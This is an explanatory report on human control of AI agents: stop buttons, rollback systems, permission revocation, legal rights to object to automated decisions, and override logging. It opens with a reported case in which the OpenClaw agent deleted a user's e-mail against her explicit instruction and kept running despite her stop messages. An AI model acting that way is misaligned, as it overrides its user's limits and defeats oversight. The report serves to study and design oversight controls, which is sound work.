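In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, couldn't stop OpenClaw, an open-source agent, from deleting her e-mail. She ran it on a Mac mini and controlled it from her phone. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so.

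Her screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over the next three minutes while it continued to run deletion commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her message telling the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer.

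Goldman (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) reported that it deleted more than 200 e-mails. One command in the screenshot was meant to "trash" everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so she may have been able to restore them.

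Yue attributed the deletions to compaction, the same shortening of long conversations that can drop a user's limits in Claude Code. The setup had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed her original instruction. This is plausible, but it is her diagnosis and not the result of a published investigation.

Compaction explains the lost instruction better than it explains the failed stop messages, because those messages were new. The program may have held them until the current run ended, or the model may have received them and carried on, but both explanations are guesses. The agent later told Yue that it had violated her instruction and promised not to do it again. However, a language model's apology is not a record of what went wrong, and the promise did not change the software.

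Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. Code that blocked deletion unless Yue clicked to approve it would still have worked after compaction. The case also shows why a stop control has to work from wherever the person is. Yue could stop the agent by killing its processes, but only from a different device than the one in her hand.

### What developers tell models to do

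Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to accept being stopped. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should not undermine the ability of those it legitimately answers to, including the company and its users, to correct or shut down their AI systems. Claude may say it disagrees, but it should not resist through deception or sabotage. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec lets a user's later instruction override an earlier one, so "stop" replaces the original task. The model also may not make evading shutdown a goal of its own.

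These rules can work only if the model receives the message, understands it and behaves as its developer intended. Even then, they can't stop the subprocess in the earlier example, which deletes files without further input from the model. Chen and colleagues point out that a shell command can combine many small steps into one operation. That makes the agent more efficient, but if the harness checks for a stop only between commands, hundreds of deletions may finish before the stop takes effect. A comment in one of the OpenClaw commands, "Keep looping until we clear everything old", suggests that the command was this kind of operation.

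A stop therefore has to run in ordinary code outside the model. The model can still help with an orderly stop. Once the harness has blocked all new actions, it can prompt the model to list what it started and what it left half done. The harness should check that list against its own records, since the list may omit the sub-agent. Some laws require a stop function, and the next section covers them.

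### GoEX and checking actions afterwards

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for letting agents act first and having people check the results. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an outcome than to read the code that will produce it. Because wrong actions then take effect before anyone checks them, GoEX, their open-source system for running an agent's actions, needed both undo and "damage confinement", which limits what an agent can reach when nobody can undo its actions.

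GoEX can undo database changes in two ways. It can hold a change open until the user accepts it, which guarantees a clean reversal but slows the database and can make other users wait. Or it can complete the change immediately and have a language model write a command to reverse it. The second method handles more users but depends on the model's command being right, so GoEX first tests the command on a small mock database. For files, GoEX can have the model write a reversal command, or it can restore an earlier version with Git, a system that records changes to files.

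Actions in web services are harder to undo because each service has its own commands. Developers can specify the reversal for each action, such as deleting a Slack message after sending it, or let the model suggest one. GoEX records whether each suggestion worked and uses that record next time. Patil and colleagues describe this as letting the model "be wrong at most once". One failed reversal is too many if the action deletes the only copy of a dataset, so they advise developers who need a guarantee to specify the reversals themselves.

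Patil and colleagues also suggested copying an e-mail before deleting it, which would have covered Yue's case. Nobody can reliably recall a sent e-mail, so the protection against unwanted sending is to let the agent read mail but not send it. GoEX stores the user's credentials locally and releases only those for services named in the request. It checks for names with a simple text match, so a request containing "don't touch my bank" could release the bank's credential.

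Patil and colleagues described a design but did not report how often its undo worked. They also accepted that checking afterwards suits some jobs better than others. For example, tasting a cake tells you more than checking the recipe, but the process behind an audit report may matter more than the result.

### How often rollback succeeds

Two years later there was still little evidence on this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found 27 works that dealt with recovery, but none reported how often recovery succeeded, how much it lost or what resources it took.

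*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports some small tests of a system that can undo an agent's actions after a failure. RAC logs every tool call outside the model and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". When a call fails, RAC retries it and looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the reversing actions, starting with the one for the most recent call. In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the first two had to be cancelled for the agent to pass.

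| System | Clean rollbacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Clean rollbacks with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ordinary agent with instructions on recovery | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM, which plans its reversals in advance | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Each system was run only three times, so chance could easily explain the differences between them. But no system was reliable, even with only two bookings to cancel, and the more advanced model did no better.

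Undo can also run out of control. In another test, run without the usual limits, SagaLLM got stuck replanning and performed about 34,000 unnecessary reversals. Perera and colleagues had repaired and completed SagaLLM's published code before testing it, so the original might behave differently. Either way, a rollback needs its own limit and stop button.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested agents that operate a computer through its mouse and keyboard. They pushed each agent off course, gave it a chance to recover, then replayed the remaining steps of a run that had succeeded. Recovery counted only if the screen matched and the replay still completed the task. The replay can reveal a changed setting that doesn't show on the screen.

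When the agents carried on with their task, the strongest open-source model restored the earlier state less than 1 per cent of the time on average. Explicitly telling agents to return to a particular earlier state raised success by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the models. Even the best models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often failed. Newer models may do better, but a designer shouldn't assume that an agent will restore an earlier state without being asked, or that it will succeed when asked.

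Undoing an agent's changes from snapshots does not rely on the model's skill. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and running programs and records how to reverse its changes to an outside database. To roll back, the system reverses the database changes, newest first, and then restores the saved files and programs. It also tells the agent what has been restored, because the agent's history still describes changes that no longer exist. In tests on system administration and database tasks, the system added 1 to 3 per cent to completion time. The paper does not report how often rollback succeeded.

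Planarian refuses to run an action that has no known reversal. RAC assumes that such an action has no side effects, so after a failure it could report a clean rollback even though the agent had e-mailed a customer. For an agent that proceeds by default, Planarian's rule is safer, though it would block useful actions unless a person can approve them. *POLAR* (2026) proposes working out the reversal before the action and showing it to whoever approves the action. A notice in an objection window could include the same information.

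Planarian also waits for any command in progress to finish before it takes a snapshot or rolls back. That keeps the saved state consistent, but rollback can't serve as an emergency stop because the harness has to interrupt the command first.

### Undo that erases someone else's work

A rollback can pass its own test for success and still do harm. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, followed that with someone else's edit, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. Each method gave the same result on all four test files.

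| Method | Later edit was in another paragraph | Later edit was on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Erased the later edit | Erased the later edit |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Merge the versions | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one | Left the file alone |

Restoring the whole file returned it exactly to its starting state, so a test that checked only for that state would have passed. Leaving the file alone doesn't complete the undo, but it lets a person decide which text to keep.

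In Git, the agent saved a change and a colleague saved another on top of it. The usual command for undoing the latest change then removed the colleague's change from the project's current history and left the agent's in place. An undo command should therefore specify which change to reverse and check that nothing has been built on it.

Waghmare and Sufi say an action can be undone exactly only if the earlier state was fully recorded, the authority to restore it exists, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Few actions meet all three conditions. Their draft catalogue covers 536 tools that agents can call, 203 of which change something. It classes 31 of those 203 (15 per cent) as exactly restorable and 115 (57 per cent) as irreversible. These labels are uncertain, because one of the paper's authors reviewed 148 tools with AI help and agreed with the catalogue on only half, usually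 judging the others harder to undo. If that reviewer is right, fewer actions than the catalogue suggests can be allowed to proceed on the grounds that they can be undone.

### Revoking a permission everywhere

A permission can remain in effect in several places after a user deletes it. The running agent may have loaded the old rule at the start of its session, a sub-agent may have its own copy of the token, and a scheduled job may use the token again at midnight. Some services don't check whether a token has been revoked and accept it until it expires. If such a token lasts an hour and the user revokes it after one minute, it could work for another 59 minutes.

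Tokens that expire after five minutes reduce this gap. A stricter design keeps the real credential only in a proxy, a separate program that checks the agent's current permission before passing on each request. Changing one record in the proxy blocks the agent, its sub-agents and its scheduled jobs, provided none of them has another route to the service.

Revocation can prevent undo. In the earlier example, revoking the payment credential prevents another purchase, but it may also prevent the refund. The harness should keep a separate recovery credential that the agent cannot use, limited to refunds and other reversals. Without one, the person has to choose between stopping further harm and repairing the harm already done.

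### Acceptance tests

A buyer or designer can test these controls before giving an agent access to anything that matters. The tests should run in a copy of the real system with a test payment account. Someone should press stop at different moments, including during a long command and just as a payment goes out.

The first measure is the time from the stop command to the last effect. In the example it is 20 seconds, because the payment company took the money at 14:00:20. Testers need to take this time from the files, the wiki and the payment company's records, since the agent's screen may show "stopped" much earlier. They should report the slowest result as well as the average, and repeat the test with the network down, with the model not responding, and from a phone, which is a test Yue's setup would have failed.

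The second is the share of effects that the system reverses. The example has 157 effects: 150 deleted files, six wiki edits and a payment. If the system reverses everything except the payment, it scores 99.4 per cent but the programmer has still lost $200, so testers should report each type of effect separately. They should also make a legitimate change between the agent's action and the undo, and check that the undo preserves it. Running the next step of the job, as in Bang and colleagues' test, can reveal damage that a comparison of files would miss.

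The third is whether a revoked permission fails on its next use. Testers should confirm that the action works, then revoke the permission and immediately try again through the main agent, a running subprocess, a sub-agent and a scheduled job. The refusal has to come from the proxy or the outside service. If the model declines to try, the credential may still work. *Always-On Agents* recommends a related test, in which an agent retries an action after its authority has lapsed.

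A few successful tests are weak evidence that revocation works reliably. If a revoked permission fails in all of 20 independent trials, it could still work as much as 14 per cent of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Sixty such trials without an error lower that limit to about 5 per cent.

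## Legal rights to object, opt out and withdraw

The controls described so far are for the people who run an agent. When an automated system refuses a loan application, the applicant has no stop button, so their chance to object depends on the law. Some legal rights apply before the system decides, while others apply only to a decision already made or to what the company does next.

### Limits before a decision

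Article 22 of the GDPR (European Union, 2016) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, although the wording sounds like an opt-out that a person has to use.

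The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and told her roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The court held that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, neither company would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A designer therefore can't assume that human approval at the end takes a system outside Article 22. An agent that ranks job applicants could fall under it if the employer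 almost always rejects applicants the agent ranks low.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions in three cases: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Lenders would benefit from a broad reading of "necessary". The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would let a decision count as necessary even if a person could have made it instead.

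The UK had the same rule until 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025's main changes to the rules on automated decisions took effect. The Act generally permits significant automated decisions if the company provides certain safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, and the new rules do not cover earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A briefing published by the UK Parliament criticised the bill for removing, for most data, the right not to have computers make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement.

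California requires businesses to notify people before using automated technology for a significant decision, and generally to let them opt out. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) records the approval of these rules, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The opt-out needs its own link on the business's website, according to Mondaq's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*.

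A California business does not have to let consumers opt out of an automated decision if it lets them appeal the decision afterwards to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn it. Under this exception the appeal replaces the opt-out, although Mondaq describes the appeal as something every consumer must receive.

Colorado's new law also requires notice beforehand. It applies to technology that "materially influences" important decisions and replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (July 2026), but a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it.

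### Challenges after a decision

When a company bases an automated decision on a contract or consent, Article 22 requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The UK's new Article 22C provides similar rights and also requires the company to tell people about the decisions it has made about them. Neither law suspends the decision while a person reviews it, so someone who is refused a loan goes without it during the review.

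In Colorado, people who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the US privacy group EPIC, notes that many of the organisations likely to make such decisions are exempt. It adds that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, so individuals can't sue under it.

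In one case, the UK Act requires human review even if nobody objects. Police and other law enforcement bodies may withhold the usual information and rights if, for example, providing them would harm an investigation. They must then reconsider the automated decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The organisation must start this review itself because the person may not know there is anything to challenge.

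### Stopping future use of personal data

Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, and requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. If someone lets a company's assistant use their e-mail by clicking "Allow" once, the company shouldn't make them write to customer support to end that permission. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful. It also may not end all use of the data, because the company may have another legal ground for some of it.

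Article 21 lets a person object, for reasons related to their own situation, when a company uses their data without consent because it claims a legitimate interest, or when an organisation uses their data for a public task. The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. While it checks, the person can require it to restrict its use of the data. A person can object to direct marketing without giving a reason, and the company must always stop.

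People may also use technical specifications to make these objections to online services automatically. A personal agent could in principle object to marketing on its user's behalf on every site it visits, which would save the user much of the effort.

The right to object may become more important if the EU changes the GDPR. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, approved a text that would presume companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). The article relays an account from the privacy group noyb and says the text would also cover people who have never been customers of an AI company. They could object under Article 21, but only if they knew the company had their data. The text is not law. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament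 has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### Whether an unused veto counts as human involvement

Suppose a lender's system shows each loan refusal to an employee and sends it to the applicant after ten minutes unless the employee objects. If the employee is at lunch, the refusal goes out unreviewed, and the applicant's legal rights can depend on whether the law treats it as automated.

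Under the UK's general rule, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". European regulators' guidance on Article 22 requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. California's rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which the National Law Review explains as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who never opened the case meets none of these standards, regardless of how long they had to object.

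The UK Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The ten-minute window would probably provide that opportunity even if nobody used it.

Lenders and most other organisations can't rely on that weaker test. They should treat a decision as automated unless their records show that someone considered the case. Even then, the decision may still count as automated, because an employee may glance at a hundred refusals and object to none. UK ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, opened a consultation on updated guidance.

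### The power to override and stop under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people supervising them can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can safely halt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Supervisors must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The requirement covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but it gives the power to override to the lender's staff, not to the applicant.

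Article 14 generally doesn't require high-risk systems to wait for approval. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. An organisation must not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law exempts some uses in policing, migration and border control.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. By April, negotiators had converged on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026). The EU adopted the change on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, and it is now in force. A coding agent that deletes build files isn't high-risk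 under the Act just because it can do damage, so many agents will never need an Article 14 stop button.

### An automated refusal of credit under four laws

Suppose a lender's system refuses a personal loan on 1 March 2027 and no employee considers the case. Suppose also that each law in the table takes effect on schedule and covers the lender.

| Law | What the lender must do unasked | What the applicant can do | Deadline for the lender |
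|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR | Have a legal ground for automating the decision, and disclose the automation | Ask for a person to intervene, and contest the refusal | One month from the request, or three in complex cases |
| UK | Provide information about the decision | Ask for a person to intervene, and contest the refusal | None in Article 22C itself |
| California | Give notice before use, and offer an opt-out or a human appeal | Opt out or appeal, depending on what the lender offers | 15 business days to stop after an opt-out; normally 45 days to answer an appeal |
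| Colorado | Give notice before use, and explain the refusal | Correct data and, in some cases, ask for human review | 30 days from the refusal for the explanation |

If an applicant asked for human intervention on 10 March, the GDPR would give the lender until 10 April to tell them what it has done, or until 10 June if it extends the deadline. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* describes a 30-day limit in Colorado, which in this case would end on 31 March whether or not the applicant had made a request.

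If the applicant does nothing, the refusal stands under all four laws. But in the EU a lender without a valid exception has already broken the law, and a regulator could act without a request from the applicant. If the lender relied heavily on a credit agency's score, the agency needs a legal ground too.

The California rules may cover few ordinary loans, even though lending is on their list of significant decisions. The state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of what a lender collects for a personal loan. Federal credit law requires lenders to notify applicants of a decision, normally within 30 days of a complete application, and to give the reasons for a refusal or tell applicants how to get them. It doesn't give applicants a general right to human review.

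A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit is due to give applicants a more specific right from 20 November 2026. It lets them ask for human intervention when a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if the processing isn't fully automated. They can also request an explanation and a review of the decision, though the reviewer may reach the same one.

### The EU withdrawal function for online contracts

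Most of these laws let the company design the control. A much more specific rule has applied since 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). It covers online contracts that EU consumers have a right to cancel, usually within 14 days and without giving a reason. The directive calls cancelling "withdrawal", but it reverses a purchase already made, whereas withdrawing consent affects only future use of data.

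The text published by the Council of the EU (2023) requires the seller to provide a function labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The function must be easy to find, prominently displayed, and available throughout the withdrawal period. It may ask the consumer to give or confirm only their name, which contract they want to cancel, and where to send the confirmation.

To guard against accidental cancellations, the consumer then presses a second control labelled "confirm withdrawal" or something equally clear. The seller must promptly send an acknowledgement that the consumer can keep, stating what they submitted and when. A withdrawal submitted before the deadline is on time even if the seller reads it later.

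The directive's introduction adds that someone who has logged in should not have to identify themselves again. A seller also should not make people download an app to cancel a contract they made on a website. For financial services, the directive lists other manipulative practices, including repeated pop-ups about a choice the customer has already made. Member states must address at least one of the listed practices.

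Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* traces the withdrawal button to a German initiative that drew on Germany's existing cancellation button. K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026) states that every member state has implemented the rule. But Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported shortly before the June deadline that Belgium had not, so sellers there should check current Belgian law.

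### A purchase made by an agent

Suppose someone asks a shopping agent to buy one pair of headphones, and it orders two pairs from an online shop. They arrive on 5 October. For goods, the 14-day withdrawal period normally runs from delivery, so the buyer can withdraw until the end of 19 October. The buyer opens the order, chooses "withdraw from contract here", confirms, and receives a dated acknowledgement. The shop may let the buyer return just one pair through the withdrawal function, but the directive doesn't require it to.

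The right to withdraw gives consumers a legally guaranteed period to undo a purchase, but they may have to pay for return postage. It doesn't cover some purchases, such as custom-made goods or a hotel room for fixed dates. It also protects only consumers, so a programmer whose agent buys storage for a business can't rely on it.

The directive doesn't mention AI agents, which leaves several questions open:

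- If the agent exceeded its instructions, the buyer may argue that there was never a valid contract. The answer depends on national contract law and on what authority the agent appeared to have.
- The function is mandatory for contracts made through an "online interface". It is unclear how this applies when an agent orders directly from the shop's software and the buyer never sees a page on which the shop could display the button.
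- The agent might press "confirm withdrawal" itself. The second step is meant to confirm the consumer's intention, and an agent that has misunderstood its user could cancel a purchase the user wanted.

Until courts or legislators settle these questions, an agent should give the shop the buyer's own e-mail address, so that the acknowledgement doesn't go to a mailbox only the agent reads. It should also show the buyer the order, the deadline and a link to the withdrawal function. If the shop doesn't provide that function, the buyer can still send an ordinary withdrawal statement, because the function supplements the older methods.

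### Who should have to act

Most of these rights require the affected person to act first, which keeps decisions fast and cheap. Suppose a lender refuses 30,000 applications a year and a human review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every refusal would take 7,500 hours. If 12 per cent of applicants asked for a review, close to the appeal rate for Medicare Advantage denials, the reviews would take 900 hours. Many applicants know why the lender refused them and don't want to wait for a person to confirm it.

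The saving comes from leaving most errors in place. If 3,000 of the refusals were wrong and those applicants were as likely as others to ask for a review, about 360 would get one and 2,640 would not. As with the Medicare appeals, people with strong cases may be more or less likely to ask than others. There seem to be no published figures on how many people use Article 22, so the true rate could be well below 12 per cent.

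A lender can review some refusals without waiting for complaints. Suppose the 6,000 refusals closest to the cut-off included half of the wrong ones. Reviewing them would take 1,500 hours, and reviewers would see 1,500 errors, about four times as many as they would see through complaints. They would still miss some, especially if they saw the system's answer first. A right to object would remain useful for errors far from the cut-off, such as a refusal based on someone else's debts.

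## Logging overrides and testing whether they work

An applicant contesting an automated refusal and a programmer who finds 400 files missing both need a record of what the system did and on whose authority. A good record also shows whether anyone had a real chance to object. A designer has to run a test to measure what share of wrong actions people catch, because the record can't show that.

### What to record about each action

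A reviewer who wasn't there should be able to reconstruct an action from its log entry. The table gives invented entries for two actions by a coding agent, each with a 60-second objection window.

| Field | Action 841 | Action 842 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Move 400 listed build files to the trash | Upload 30 listed files to the team's wiki |
| Agent and software version | Agent A, version 5.2 | Agent A, version 5.2 |
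| Notice as shown | Saved copy, all file names included | Saved copy, 10 of 30 file names visible |
| Notice sent | 14:31:00 | 15:04:00 |
| Notice displayed | Never (screen locked) | 15:04:02 |
| Response | None | Approved by user 27 at 15:04:31 |
| Why it ran | Timeout, with the rule set to "proceed" | Approval |
| Rule that applied | Rule 12, moves to trash | Rule 15, wiki uploads |
| Who set the rule | Administrator 3, 2 September | User 27, 18 September |
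| Execution | 14:32:00, file system confirms 400 moves | 15:04:32, wiki confirms 30 uploads |
| Reversal | User 27 restored all 400 files at 16:20 | None |

An action can run because a person approved it or because the timeout passed without an objection. The log therefore needs separate fields for the person's response and the reason the action ran. If a programmer objects a second too late, the response is "refused", but the action still ran because of the timeout.

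The display field helps show whether a person's silence is evidence that they accepted the action. For the first notice, it is not. The entry should come from the device that displayed the notice, because the server's records show only that the notice was sent.

The saved copy of the notice lets a reviewer judge the supervisor's decision by what the supervisor saw at the time. User 27 approved 30 uploads after seeing ten file names. A reviewer who later reads the full list may find the mistake obvious, although the screen didn't show it.

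*Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a similar but shorter list of required fields from OWASP, a software security organisation: the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome of the decision. Those fields suit systems that need approval before acting. When an action proceeds by default there may be no approver, so the log also needs the timeout rule and the name of whoever set it. Without that name, the record of action 841 would identify only a programmer who was at lunch when the action went ahead.

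The execution field should come from the file system, the wiki or the payment company. Zhu and Cai call an agent's success verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it. The log should include the software version because an investigator may need to repeat the action. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, flags logs that omit the version, are kept by hand or cover only a sample of events.

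### Logging duties under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification logs, although *ComplianceAtlas* treats an operator's identity and several other fields as mandatory. The biometric logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. They should therefore identify the two people who must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

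For other high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, the article doesn't expressly require a record of whether an employee opened the case. A lender that wants to prove meaningful human involvement will need to record more than the article lists.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and market it under their name, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* explains that Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. A lender whose logs are on its supplier's servers should secure access to them in the contract, because its own duty covers only logs under its control. All three articles start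 to apply on the same postponed dates as the stop function in Article 14, in December 2027 and August 2028.

Keeping a log doesn't satisfy the separate duty to provide human oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the wording of the logging rule and still fail to support a finding about oversight, if a reviewer can't work out from it what happened and how the events relate. Suppose a lender's log contains 30,000 lines reading "refusal sent". A reviewer could tell that the system recorded events, but not whether an employee could have stopped one. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks for a named reviewer, that person's authority, the conditions for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened, and doesn't accept an organisational chart as a substitute.

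*Right to History* (2026) argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider who holds the log, whereas on a personal computer the user is provider, deployer and overseer at once. This probably overstates the user's legal duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, and most personal agents aren't high-risk. But someone whose own agent deletes their e-mail still has no company to ask for a log, so the software has to keep a usable one on the user's machine.

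### The recorder in automated cars

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, has a much more specific logging rule. UNECE describes these systems as having primary control of the vehicle for extended periods without further commands from the driver. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020).

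A car with such a system must carry a data storage system for automated driving. It timestamps a short list of events, including the driving system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, and beginning an emergency manoeuvre. It also records whether the driver took control with the off switch or with the steering wheel, brake or accelerator.

The recorder also distinguishes silence from consent. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally a controlled stop, and the recorder stores that as its own event. An investigator can see that the car requested a takeover, none followed, and the car then stopped. A coding agent's log could record "asked", "no response" and "timeout rule applied" in the same way.

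According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the recorder's main purpose is to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control. Regulators can also use the data to settle liability, but they did not design the requirements mainly for that. The short list of recorded events fits the main purpose. It shows that a driver braked, but not why or what the driver saw. An investigator would need that information to judge whether the driver had a fair chance to act. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work on the recorder for a planned UN regulation on automated driving more generally, where incident investigation is an explicit aim alongside safety monitoring.

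### Tamper evidence, retention and privacy

A log is weak evidence if the organisation under investigation can edit it without being detected. One protection is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, and changing even one character of the data changes the code. If someone changes entry 512 from "no response" to "approved", its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 513.

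An insider with control of the whole log could still rewrite the remaining 488 entries so that the hashes match again, or delete the last 50. The system can expose this by sending its latest hash to an outside party every hour. The insider can then avoid detection only by limiting changes to entries logged since the last hash was sent. The agent should have no permission to edit the log. A hash chain can't reveal an event that the system never recorded or an entry that was false from the start, which is another reason to take execution results from outside services.

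Six months may be too short to keep log entries. When Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed its computer's fraud findings, they spanned almost two years. The retention period should depend on how long errors take to surface and how long people have to challenge them.

However, keeping logs for a long time reduces privacy for the staff recorded in them as well as for the people the logged actions concern. The sample record shows that user 27 took 29 seconds to approve 30 uploads. An employer with a year of such entries could rank staff by speed, and the supervisor who checked least would rank first. If the employer rewarded objections instead, staff could object to harmless actions. Either practice would distort the behaviour that the log is supposed to measure.

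An organisation could keep each log entry's action, rule and outcome for several years, but delete screen contents and exact response times after a few months. To delete this data without breaking the hash chain, it can store the data separately and keep only the hashes in the chain. It can also replace names with codes, and give the key to someone other than the supervisors' manager. The log can't be fully anonymous where the law requires names, as it does for biometric matches. The log shouldn't contain passwords or customer records if a reference to them would do.

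### Finding the important choices in a long record

Even a complete and accurate log is of little use if nobody can find the entry that matters. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can find the decisions in a coding agent's work that a user should check. One part uses 100 real sessions in which the user objected to something, such as a clean-up step that risked deleting saved data. The model reads the record up to just before the objection, names the decision that most needs checking, and cites one or two pieces of evidence.

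With the plain record, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of sessions. For the three models compared by record length, the average fell from 66.7 per cent in the shortest third of sessions to 42.2 per cent in the longest third.

Sun and colleagues also tried organising the record first, using ordinary code rather than a language model to group events by task and link each request to the action and response that followed. In the longest third of sessions, this raised the share where the models identified the correct evidence by 10.8 percentage points, though only to 53 per cent. The gain is a good reason to give a request, its actions and their results a shared identifier in the log.

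With organised records, GPT-5.6 Terra cited correct evidence more often but didn't describe the decision any better. The share of sessions in which it cited correct evidence rose from 54 to 58 per cent, while its score for describing the decision fell very slightly, from 0.513 to 0.508 out of 1.

These figures may overstate how well a model would do on an ordinary log. Every session in the test contained a decision worth checking, and the models were told so, whereas most entries in a real log need no attention. The correct answers came from users' objections, so they excluded any harmful decision that the user overlooked. The benchmark is therefore least informative about the errors that people miss. The readers were also models, and people may find different things. A reviewer who uses a model to shorten a log should also read a random sample of the entries it left out.

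### Why an override rate can't be read alone

Many organisations will look first at the override rate, because any log can supply it. The rate combines three quantities. With p as the share of actions that are wrong, d as the detection rate and f as the share of good actions that people stop by mistake:

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Two very different systems can have the same rate of 3 per cent.

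| Per 1,000 actions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 30 | 200 |
| Wrong actions that people stop | 30 (100%) | 20 (10%) |
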